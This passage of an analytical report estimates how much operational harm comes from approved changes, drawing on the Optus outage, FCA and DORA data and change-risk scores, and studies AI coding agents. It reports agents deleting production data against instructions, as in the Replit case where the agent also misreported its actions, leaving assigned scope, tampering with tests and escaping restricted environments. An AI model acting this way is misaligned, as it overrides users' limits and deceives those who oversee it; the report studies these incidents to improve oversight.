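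Kerry Schott's review listed ten mistakes and concluded that staff had not followed the correct process. Some engineers had missed the planning meetings. The paperwork described the work as urgent and its risk as "no impact", and the equipment inventory listed the firewall as low risk. Alerts went off at both companies during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs were a side effect of the work, while Optus's engineers asked Nokia about theirs and did nothing further. The checks after the upgrade missed a rise in failed calls, and Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure.

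According to RNZ's (2025) summary of the review, Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia had "selected and approved an incorrect method".

Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed their process exactly as written: they chose a procedure, colleagues checked it, and an engineer carried it out. On this view, the review counts following the document as a mistake because the document was wrong. The objection is strong for the engineer who did the upgrade but weaker for the planning, since skipping a meeting is an ordinary breach of procedure if attendance was required. The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different rules. The upgrade complied with the procedure that Nokia selected, but selecting an outdated procedure broke the process that Optus considers correct.

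The Optus upgrade clearly counts as an approved change, because three people reviewed the procedure, but whether it counts as policy-compliant depends on whose account one believes. Courts may not need to decide whether it complied. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court, alleging that on 1,005 occasions it failed both to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. Those duties concern results and apply whether or not anyone approved the upgrade.

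### Estimating the authorized share

The authorized share is the product of two fractions:

*authorized share = share of incidents caused by changes × share of those incidents in which the change was approved*

For the first fraction, the table below uses Google's 68% and the FCA's 24% and 7.4%. For the second, 80% to 99% is a reasonable range for organizations that require review of nearly all changes. ING's rules suggest a value near the top of that range, but the AT&T case and the FCC's notice show that it isn't safe to assume 100%. The lower end is a judgment, since no dataset establishes it.

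| Set of incidents | Caused by changes | Authorized share if 80% of these were approved | Authorized share if 99% were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google outages, 2010–2017 | 68% | 54% | 67% |
| High-severity incidents, British financial firms, 2019 | 24% | 19% | 24% |
| Customer-facing incidents, British financial firms, 2019 | 7.4% | 6% | 7% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the first fraction. Using Google's figure instead of the FCA's lowest makes the result nine times as large, while going from one end of the approval range to the other changes it by about a quarter. Agreeing on which incidents to count and when to blame a change would therefore improve the estimate more than better records of approval would.

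The calculation assumes that both fractions describe the same incidents. None of the three sources reports the approval fraction for its own incidents, so for Google and British finance the table uses a range based on a Dutch bank and some telecom companies. The approval fraction could also vary with severity. If people skip review mostly in emergencies, when systems are already fragile, unapproved changes may cause a larger share of the worst incidents than of minor ones.

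Unrecorded changes are a further difficulty because investigators can easily put their effects in another category. In *Incidents*, changes accounted for about a third of customer impact and drifted settings for a further fifth. If all of the drift came from unapproved edits and all the other changes were approved, approved changes would account for only about 62% of the impact from changes, well below the range in the table. Authorized changes would still account for about a third of all customer impact, because counting the drift as changes raises the share of impact due to changes by the same factor as it lowers the approved share. In general, failing to recognize unapproved changes as changes distorts both fractions, but the errors cancel when the fractions are multiplied.

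All of these figures use "approved" in its strict sense. If "authorized" means only "permitted", the second fraction is close to 100% for incidents that the organization's own staff and software set off, so the authorized share nearly equals the share caused by changes. If it means "policy-compliant", the fraction must be lower than for approved changes, because some approved changes break a rule when staff carry them out. How much lower is unknown, and the dispute over Optus suggests that even a careful investigation may not settle whether a particular change complied.

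### Why a high share is not a verdict on review

Approved changes can cause most of the harm simply because nearly all changes are approved. Their share of the harm depends on how many changes skip review and how risky those are. For example, if an organization makes 100,000 changes a year and approves 99,000 of them, approved changes would cause 1,584 incidents at a failure rate of 1.6% (the overall rate at the FCA's sample firms). The 1,000 unapproved changes would cause 100 incidents at a failure rate of 10% (an invented figure). Approved changes would then cause 94% of the incidents, although each unapproved change is about six times as likely to fail.

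In general, let *a* be the fraction of all changes that are approved, and let *r* be the failure rate of unapproved changes divided by that of approved ones. If each failed change causes one incident, the share *S* of change-related incidents that approved changes cause is:

*S = a / (a + (1 − a) × r)*

When *a* is 99%, *S* depends little on how risky unapproved changes are. *S* is 99% if they are no riskier than approved changes and 94% if they are six times as risky. Even if every unapproved change failed, approved changes would still cause 61% of the incidents.

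The same formula gives a rough check on the 80% to 99% range used above. If unapproved changes are about six times as risky as approved ones, *S* falls to 80% only when almost 4% of all changes skip review. In an organization where a larger share skips review, *S* would be below the range.

Working backwards from incidents to risk is harder, because a small error in *a* can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a company knows that approved changes caused 94% of its change-related incidents. If 1% of its changes are unapproved, those changes are about six times as risky as the rest, but if 5% are unapproved, they are only about 1.2 times as risky. Few companies are likely to know their unapproved share that precisely, because changes missing from their records are hard to count.

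Incident counts also leave out the changes that reviewers stopped. Suppose the same organization's reviewers rejected 2,000 proposals during the year. If half of those would have caused an incident, review prevented 1,000 incidents, and if none would have, it only caused delay, but the incident records would be the same either way. To find out which was true, someone would have to learn what the rejected changes would have done, for example by running them in a test environment.

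Hindsight also distorts the records by turning actions that looked compliant into breaches. At Optus, Nokia had not isolated the equipment in any of the six previous upgrades of this type. The review found that this time the network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. That decision helped cause the outage, but it would have looked like good practice if traffic had also been diverted.

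A setting for emergency calls is a similar case. To protect these calls, Optus had cut the time that a call keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10. The regulator had raised concerns that one model of phone could not reconnect to the emergency number when a call failed. The review identified the short setting as the only significant difference between how Optus and other networks handled these calls, which made it a possible cause of the failures. Optus has since restored the setting to 600 seconds.

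Investigators look for broken rules mainly after something has gone wrong, which affects any count of policy-compliant changes. If they studied successful changes as closely, they would probably find missed meetings, old documents and careless risk ratings too. A fairer comparison would judge each change by the ticket, procedure and rules as they stood beforehand, and apply the same test to a random sample of changes that caused no trouble.

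## Harm from changes made by AI agents

The estimates so far describe changes made by people and conventional automation. As with those changes, most of the AI agents in public reports of harm were using access that somebody had given them, and often no attacker was involved. But many of the agents broke an instruction or took a step that nobody had approved. We therefore cannot assume that 80% to 99% of harmful agent actions were approved, although that range seems reasonable for ordinary changes. The catalogs of agent incidents record too little about approval to provide a better estimate for agents.

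### What the catalogs include

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest share of agent harm without an attacker, at 62 of the 72 incidents (86%) that did harm in ordinary use. Its project, ROGUE-AI, used AI models to find 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and to check each one against the most detailed source the models could open, such as a company's postmortem. The project kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Besides the 72 in ordinary use, these included 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 28 incidents from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports.

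Wang and colleagues say that in the 62 cases, the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that removed all the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club. Another agent sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency because it had the amount in the wrong unit, much like the engineer who set a retention period in hours instead of days. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents.

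A second catalog implies a much lower share. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on sources ranging from security advisories to court records. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 92 of these, something failed without any trigger from an adversary, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. The registry also covers physical machines that steer themselves and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. Without those cases, 81 records describe a generative AI agent whose own action did real harm, and 34 of them (42%) involved no adversary.

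The 86% and 42% figures probably differ mostly because the studies selected incidents differently. Wang and colleagues exclude agents whose owners were malicious, and they count the ten attack campaigns separately. Adding those ten to the 72 would lower their share from 86% to 76%. They also cover a later period, in which incidents without an attacker became much more common. Their 199 incidents include 13 without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026.

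Neither percentage measures how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate this, because it has no count of the agents in use or the tasks they ran, and because there is seldom a public report when a safeguard works. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could affect what they collect and how they label it.

Users' complaints to software makers provide a larger sample from a narrower setting. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started from 16,586 issues in the public trackers of 13 AI models used for coding. Three language models voted to narrow these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity. People rarely open an issue to report that an agent behaved well, so this dataset cannot be used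 to estimate a failure rate either.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) is the smallest of the four studies and gives the most detail on each case. It reconstructs 30 episodes involving the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan chose episodes in which the public record showed what the user expected, what the agent did and how the user responded. One researcher categorized them all, and the selection favors well-documented incidents, so the counts describe only those 30 episodes.

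### No attacker does not mean authorized

Wang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the 72 incidents that did harm in ordinary use. In 10, the agent pursued its goal by leaving its assigned scope, tampering with tests or escaping a restricted environment. In 7 others, it broke an explicit rule from its user or owner. Only 10 of the 72 incidents had an attacker, so at least 7 of these 17 were among the 62 without one. Wang and colleagues' summary of the 62, that the agent did its task and missed a hazard, fits those incidents less well.

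The two largest categories are harder to classify. In 23 incidents the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount. In 21 it had "unchecked authority", meaning that it did roughly what somebody had asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have made subject to confirmation or a limit. That definition compares the agent with an imagined human process, not with the rules of the organization that ran it. The label therefore covers both steps that had standing approval, because the organization had deliberately let the agent act alone, and unapproved steps, where the agent skipped a review that the organization's rules required.

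The table below recodes the categories by three of the four senses of "authorized". It leaves out "intended" because hardly anyone in these reports wanted what the agent did.

| Category | Incidents | Permitted | Approved | Policy-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: wrong target | 23 of 72 | probably | unclear | unclear |
| Wang and colleagues: unchecked authority | 21 of 72 | probably | unclear | unclear |
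| Wang and colleagues: left its scope | 10 of 72 | varies | probably not | no |
| Wang and colleagues: broke a user's rule | 7 of 72 | probably | probably not | no |
| Al Hasan and Biswas: broke a constraint or instruction | 221 of 547 | unclear | unclear | no |
| Al Hasan and Biswas: destructive operation | 134 of 547 | unclear | no, by definition | unclear |
| Al Hasan and Biswas: authorization bypass | 100 of 547 | unclear | probably not | no |
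| Yan: control worked, but its coverage was hidden | 17 of 30 | varies | unclear | varies |
| Yan: user treated a written instruction as enforced | 5 of 30 | yes | probably not | no |
| Yan: user did not know of a capability | 5 of 30 | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Yan: enforced control failed | 3 of 30 | yes, despite a rule against it | no | no |

Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents from ordinary use. The share that involved approved actions could be anywhere from zero to about 76%. The upper end assumes approval in every incident except the 17 in which the agent left its scope or broke a rule. The labels behind this range are also uncertain. When another AI model labeled the incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause in only 55 of the 72.

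Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several labels per failure, and they labeled 221 of the 547 failures (40%) as broken constraints. The share that involved a broken constraint, an unauthorized destructive operation or a bypass of access controls is between 40% and 83%, depending on how much the three labels overlap. Some of the broken constraints may have been minor, such as an instruction about how to structure code, so they may not all have involved the agent exceeding its authority.

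Al Hasan and Biswas define destructive operations as irreversible deletions without authorization, so the 134 in that category exclude any deletion that a user approved and later regretted. That failure would have to go under another label. In one of their cases, the agent caused harm while staying within its instructions. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset, apparently without setting a budget. Claude Code chose a database costing $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of about $2,400, for a setup that should have cost roughly $30.

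Kumar and colleagues recorded too little about authority and tool access for those fields to be recoded, but they did record how independently the agent acted. In 38 failures, a generative AI agent acted and no adversary was involved. In 33 of these, the agent took consequential steps without a person confirming each one. In another 4, an assistant was answering a user's request, and in only 1 did a person have to confirm consequential actions. Very few of these failures came from an action that somebody had approved individually, but this is not evidence that approval prevents harm. Nobody knows how many agents ran in each mode, and people who approved a bad command themselves may be less likely to report it as the agent's failure.

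### Rules that people thought were in force

Yan's episodes help explain why these actions are so hard to classify. An organization that reviews its engineers' changes usually has a written procedure and a log of approvals. A person using a coding agent may have only a sentence in a chat, a settings file and some experience of what the agent did before.

A developer wrote 14 rules forbidding Gemini CLI to run dangerous commands, including deleting a branch, which is a separate line of work in a code repository. The tool listed the rules as active but did not apply them to that kind of command, and the agent deleted a branch twice. The tool technically permitted a deletion that the policy forbade, even though the developer had followed the product's instructions.

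A failed control like this was rare in Yan's sample. More often, a control worked as designed but covered less than the user believed. One person kept safety rules in a subfolder of a project and expected them to apply whenever Claude Code worked there. But the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited a file another way and corrupted it, and the damage spread to the backups before the person noticed. Whether the edit complied with policy depends on whether a rule that never loaded counts as being in force.

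A Gemini CLI user told the agent, in effect, to leave recent notes alone and to show a list of old ones before deleting anything. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A reader of the incident report pointed out that the instruction had no punctuation and could be misread. The user thought they had set up an approval step, but it depended entirely on how the model interpreted the message.

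In 3 of Yan's 30 episodes, the agent's software refused an action that the user had clearly allowed. Some Codex users had chosen full access with no approval questions, but the desktop app still rejected deletions they had explicitly ordered. A hidden setting overrode the visible one, and the users could not approve the deletions because they had turned approval questions off.

No user in the 30 reports described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 reports the user noticed only after the damage was done. This is partly a selection effect, because a user who stopped an agent in time would have had less to report.

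The year 2026 also saw agents act far outside anything that their operators had authorized.

### What the sources say about the reports themselves

Press accounts of agent incidents are often wrong in their details and occasionally wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues confirmed 168 of their 253 incidents as first recorded. They corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name, and could not confirm 7. The remaining 2 conflicted with their sources. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

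Most disputes are less clear-cut than that one. In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, the parties agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether to blame the AI, the person using it or the permissions that applied to both.

### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's four sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says no customer contacted the company about it.

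Despite the public argument, on both accounts the deletion was permitted because access was broader than it should have been. The Financial Times reported that AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer in this case had broader permissions than expected.

It is less clear whether the change was approved. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but does not say whether it did so this time or whether the engineer had turned that setting off. The Financial Times reported that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the outage, which suggests that no such rule had covered this kind of access before. In that case, the change may have met Amazon's review requirements because there were none. If the usual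 rule did apply and the misconfigured role let the engineer bypass it, the change was unapproved.

Amazon also called the involvement of AI a coincidence, since any tool or person with that role could have caused the same outage. The role did permit the deletion, but it is unclear how likely an engineer working by hand would have been to delete the whole environment. Judging that would require the record of what Kiro was asked and what it saw. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the deletion in a simulation, and they think such reports leave out too much of what happened beforehand.

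Amazon employees also told the Financial Times of a second outage, involving the company's assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon replied that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both accounts could be accurate if the incident disrupted only internal systems.

### Amazon's retail outages, early 2026

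The Financial Times reported that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). During an outage in early March, some customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed a code deployment (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

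The Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). It also listed, as a contributing factor, new use of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon soon deleted the reference to AI.

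Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI and says its systems let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. The note and the reply don't necessarily conflict, because the note covered several months and the reply covers incidents from about a week.

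The new approval rule is also disputed. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote in an internal email that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, and in its own statement it called reports of new approval requirements false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* still treats the extra reviews as established and presents them as a lesson in human oversight. The reported email and the denial could both be accurate if Amazon considered the rule and then dropped or softened it. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* mentions reports that the company might add "controlled friction" for AI-assisted changes to critical parts of the site.

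According to Amazon, an engineer, not an AI agent, made the change in the one incident that involved AI. The engineer used their own permissions, so a log of agent actions would not show the change. A rule requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had reported using the tool. To catch the problem, the senior engineer would also have needed to know that the wiki was out of date.

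### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a Replit customer. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Wang and colleagues report that the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, and that the agent later misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

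Researchers disagree about the cause. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that ran unauthorized commands, and see the case as evidence of a deeper inability to follow instructions and understand the operational context. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. This meant a routine step such as running tests could wipe live data, even though the command did not look like a change to production. When they recreated the incident offline, models destroyed the data only when the tests used the live database.

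The explanations are compatible, since an instruction to change nothing and a separate test database could each have prevented the loss. The deletion was permitted, because the agent held credentials for the production database, but it was neither approved nor policy-compliant, because the user had forbidden changes without permission. The Replit incident is therefore a poor example of an approved change going wrong, although no attacker was involved and the agent was working on a task its user had given it.

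Kumar and colleagues classify the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without separate approval while working on a task the user had delegated. This distinction applies to most of the cases above. A user who approves a task has not necessarily approved each command the agent chooses, and the agent's credentials often allow far more than the task needs.

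### Whether AI-assisted changes fail more often

Incident catalogs leave out changes that went well, so they cannot show whether AI makes changes riskier. The number of incidents without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' collection rose about sevenfold from 2025 to 2026, assuming the rate of the first ten months holds for the full year. If agents took ten times as many actions in 2026 as in 2025, the number of incidents per action would have fallen. Better reporting could also account for part of the rise.

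The best broad evidence comes from the DORA surveys, in which respondents from many organizations report on all deployments. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% reduction in delivery stability. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, greater use of AI was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. The 2025 measure of instability combines the change failure rate with the share of deployments made to repair an incident.

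These results make it more likely than not that software teams have had more failed deployments as they adopted AI, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the failures. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI sooner and test less. The surveys also mostly cover people who use AI to write code, not operations agents that change live systems.

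A real rise in the change failure rate could come from larger releases, even if individual AI-written changes are no worse. DORA suggested in 2024 that AI lets developers put more code into each release. At the FCA firms' failure rate of 1.6% per change, doubling a deployment from 20 changes to 40 raises its chance of containing a failure from 28% to 48%, although each change is as safe as before. A team could bring its change failure rate back down by releasing smaller batches, without changing how it used AI.

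Amazon said after the Kiro outage that it had not seen evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it sells such tools and gave no figures. A company that records who or what made each change, and links changes to incidents as ING does, could test this claim by comparing the failure rates of changes made by AI and by people.

Such a comparison would have to account for which jobs people give to agents. If engineers hand over routine restarts and keep difficult database migrations for themselves, the agents' changes will fail less often even if the agents are less reliable. If engineers turn to an agent mainly when a system is already failing, the comparison will make agents look less reliable than they are. The fairest test would assign similar changes to agents and engineers at random and put both through the same review.

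## Approval gates and what a reviewer can catch

Even if a company put its agents and engineers through the same review, it would still need to know how much that review catches. An approval gate lets some proposed changes through and stops others, so we can judge it like a medical screening test. Its value depends on how many harmful changes it stops, how many harmless ones it stops, and how common harmful changes are.

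### The arithmetic of a gate

Let *p* be the share of proposed changes that would cause an incident if they went ahead. The gate's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those harmful changes that the reviewer stops. Its false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless changes that the reviewer stops. If people propose *N* changes and each harmful one does damage *D* on average, then:

*harm left over = N × p × (1 − s) × D*

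*reviews per harmful change caught = 1 / (p × s)*

Suppose 2% of 10,000 changes are harmful and the reviewer recognizes half of the harmful ones. The gate stops 100 incidents and lets 100 through, and the reviewer checks 100 changes for each harmful one caught. If only 0.2% of the changes were harmful, the same reviewer would have to check 1,000 for each one caught.

Many organizations use a tool to flag changes for closer review. The tool's precision, the share of flagged changes that are harmful, then replaces *p* in the second formula. At a precision of 4%, the reviewer examines 25 flagged changes for each harmful one. A reviewer who recognizes half of the harmful changes needs 50 reviews to catch one.

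A gate is worth its cost when the harm it avoids per change exceeds the cost of reviewing and the cost of wrongly stopping good work:

*p × s × D > c + (1 − p) × f × w*

Here *c* is the cost of one review, including the wait, and *w* is the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless change.

The reviewer's information limits how high *s* can be. In the loan service example, nothing on the ticket showed that the software counted in hours, so more careful reading would not have helped. Someone who knew the service, or a test that advanced the clock by two days, might have caught the error.

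### Boards that approve nearly everything

Change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of major changes at the firms the FCA sampled, and some did not reject a single change in 2019, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA concluded that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism", in a passage that the software vendor Kosli quotes. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the pattern rubber-stamping. It adds that most firms told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess major changes, and suspects they overrated themselves.

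The 90% figure alone is weak evidence, because most proposals are harmless and a good reviewer should approve them. If 3.8% of proposals were harmful, matching the failure rate the law firm Pinsent Masons gives for major changes, a perfect board would approve about 96% of all proposals.

The approval rate is also a poor guide to the board's sensitivity. Suppose a board approves 900 of 1,000 proposals and 3.8% of the approved changes, or 34, cause incidents. If all 100 rejected proposals would also have caused incidents, the board caught 100 of 134 harmful changes, a sensitivity of 75%. If none would have, its sensitivity was zero, even though the approval and failure rates are the same.

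A board that never rejects anything is more suspicious. If 3.8% of proposals are harmful, a board that reviews 1,000 of them would see 38 harmful ones. If it had even a one-in-ten chance of rejecting each, it would have about a 2% chance of rejecting none. So a busy board with no rejections in a year almost certainly isn't stopping harmful changes by refusing them.

An approval board may still reduce harm in other ways. A team may drop a weak plan because it expects hard questions, or the board may ask for a better rollback plan before it votes, and the ticket will record only an approval. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA suggested the boards may work more like "flight control" than like an assurance function. On that reading, a board mainly keeps changes from conflicting with one another.

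Other FCA findings support governance in general. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents from changes than firms with newer ones, and the FCA reports that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. But firms that deployed often and automated more also did better. A well-run firm is likely to have several of these traits, so the comparison cannot isolate the board's effect.

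### Surveys on external approval

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) tested external approval more directly. DORA asked almost 1,000 people who work in or near software delivery whether significant changes at their organizations needed approval from an outside body such as a CAB or a senior manager. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower change failure rate. Respondents whose organizations required it were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups.

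DORA reasons that extra approvals slow releases, so teams release their changes in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. The survey data also supported this explanation.

The null result is less informative than it sounds, because the survey measured failure rates coarsely. Respondents chose one of six bands. The lowest was 0 to 15%, and the median answer in each of the top three groups fell in that band. A board that cut an organization's failure rate from 12% to 4% would not have changed that organization's answer.

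The 2.6 figure has a different weakness. DORA defined its performance groups partly by how often teams deploy and how quickly a change reaches production. A slow approval process worsens both measures almost by definition, even if it also prevents incidents.

Poor performance may also lead organizations to add approvals, rather than result from them, since DORA notes that organizations often add approvals in response to bad releases. DORA surveyed people only once, so it could not observe what happened after an organization added or removed a board. Large organizations also performed worse, which DORA attributes both to heavy process and to systems whose parts depend closely on one another. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already knew its recommended practices.

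Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports, from the firm's own research, that organizations that sent every change to a change advisory board did not have better availability or lower change failure rates. This is evidence against reviewing every change, but it doesn't show whether a board helps when it reviews only a few dangerous ones.

Together, the surveys cast doubt on whether distant committees catch many faults in routine changes, but they don't show that review in general is useless. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automatic tests, because people far from a change might not understand its implications. It would keep the CAB for coordinating teams and for business decisions that need senior approval, a role close to the FCA's "flight control".

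### Scores that choose what to review

If reviewers can't study everything, a risk score could direct them to the changes most likely to cause harm. ING's rule-based score does this badly. Kapel and colleagues tested it on about 30,000 changes from the last two months of their data and found an AUC of about 0.55. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

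The score's precision was 0.04, or one harmful change per 25 reviews, as in the calculation above. Choosing changes at random would take about 42 reviews to find one, assuming 2.4% of the changes were harmful, as in the full year. Some apparent false alarms may be harmful changes that staff never linked to an incident, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

Kapel and colleagues also report a "weighted recall" of 0.56 for the score and describe it as finding 56% of the relevant cases. Recall normally means the share of harmful changes caught (sensitivity). But the paper's formula averages recall for harmful and harmless changes, weighted by the number of each, which equals the share of all changes classified correctly. Calling every change harmless would get about 98% on this measure, or roughly 90% if the paper's extra weights for severe incidents apply. The paper doesn't report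 recall for harmful changes alone.

With an accuracy of 0.56, the score misjudged about 44% of changes. Because harmful changes are so rare, most of those must have been harmless changes that it rated high. Reviewers who see a high rating on roughly two fifths of all harmless changes have good reason to stop paying attention to it.

Models that learned from past changes did somewhat better. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.71 and a precision of 0.05, so reviewers would check an average of 20 flagged changes to find one harmful one. Kapel and colleagues prefer a similar program, LightGBM, because it had the highest weighted recall, but its precision was only 0.02, so the changes it flagged were about as likely to be harmful as changes chosen at random. XGBoost therefore looks like the better choice for reviewers. Adding data on each team's record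 doubled LightGBM's precision to 0.04 but lowered its AUC from 0.67 to 0.60. That test covered only changes with a product on record.

Kapel and colleagues recommend using such scores to rank changes, so that experts spend their time on the few with the highest scores. They warn that low precision leads to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. LightGBM's predictions depended most on the wording of the ticket, followed by the machine and the teams involved. Using the team to score a change could be unfair to a team that takes on riskier work or reports its faults more honestly.

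*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports much better results, a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, for a model at Amazon's Prime Video that judges a change only by the edited code. The precision is not comparable with ING's, because precision depends heavily on how common harmful changes are in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the test changes were risky. The model would then have wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe changes. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be only about 24% where 2.4% of changes are harmful. Prime Video had also yet to try the model during live events, when it normally freezes all deployments.

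Meta's diff risk score is the clearest published example of the trade-off between holding back changes and catching harmful ones. A diff is a proposed edit to the code, and the score estimates how likely it is to cause a severe fault for users. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested the score on past diffs to see how many faulty ones it would have held back. Meta's model at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that used about a dozen facts about the edit, the files and the author. The best alternative was a language model that the researchers trained on past diffs and then tuned to predict which ones caused severe faults.

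| Riskiest diffs held back | Severe faults caught by the regression | Severe faults caught by the tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs at random would catch the same share of faults. The regression catches nearly four times as many when it holds back the riskiest 5%, but less than twice as many when it holds back the riskiest half. Tuning improved the language models a great deal. Without it, they caught fewer faults than the regression at every level.

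"Caught" here means the gate would have held the diff back because of its score. Its author could then revise it, ask a manager for an exception, or wait until the restriction ended, for instance from Friday to Monday. A faulty diff that ships unchanged on Monday still causes a fault, although more engineers are at work to repair it. The replay therefore gives an upper limit on the harm the gate would prevent.

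The score's main benefit may be that it lets more harmless changes through. A complete code freeze stops every change, harmful or harmless, so both *s* and *f* are 100% while it lasts. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), a later version of the score let the company end major code freezes with minimal effect on customers. Meta is judging its own tool, but the claim fits the table, where half of the diffs could go ahead at the strictest setting while the gate still caught most of the faulty ones.

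### When a person approves an agent's actions

An operations agent can ask for approval far more often than colleagues ask for code review, and its requests may arrive during an incident. Most requests will be harmless. If 1 in 100 would do harm, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a reviewer who no longer reads them approves 100%. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of whether approval works. A company could learn more by occasionally sending reviewers a harmful request that cannot execute and counting how often they refuse it.

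The same ambiguity affects Microsoft's advice to let an agent act alone on patterns that the team consistently approves. A long run of approvals may mean that the action is safe, or that reviewers got used to approving it. Yan cites research on automation in which long periods of reliable operation made people monitor less closely, so a reliable agent may make its reviewers worse at catching its rare mistakes.

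If reviewers pay less attention as requests multiply, they can catch more harmful actions by reviewing fewer requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions when reviewing every action, but 80% of those in the riskiest tenth when reviewing only that tenth. With a risk score as good as Meta's regression, the riskiest tenth contains 27.9% of the harmful actions, so the reviewer would catch about 22% of all harmful actions with a tenth of the reviews. With a score that ranked actions no better than chance, the reviewer would catch only 8%.

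A reviewer also needs to see the command that will run. In one of Yan's cases, Claude Code tried to move some folders, failed because the destination was not empty, and then deleted the originals. Five project directories were lost, and there was no backup. Approval for the move would not have covered the deletion, so a gate on each command could have required a second approval, whereas a gate on the overall task would have missed it.

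Stopping an agent after it starts is a poor substitute for reviewing its actions beforehand. Among Yan's 30 episodes, the user's intervention fully contained the problem in 6 and partly contained it in 8. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then reverted the files with a destructive command without checking for unsaved work.

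### Incidents rebuilt with and without the hazard

Researchers need to run the same situation more than once to learn what would have prevented an agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues did this in the ROGUE-AI project by rebuilding 96 reported incidents as 108 offline simulations. Each simulation includes the agent's original task and the hazard that, according to the report, caused the incident. All but two also have a control, which is usually the same simulation without the hazard. In the control for the Replit simulation, for example, the tests use a temporary database instead of the live one.

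For each model, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two harm rates:

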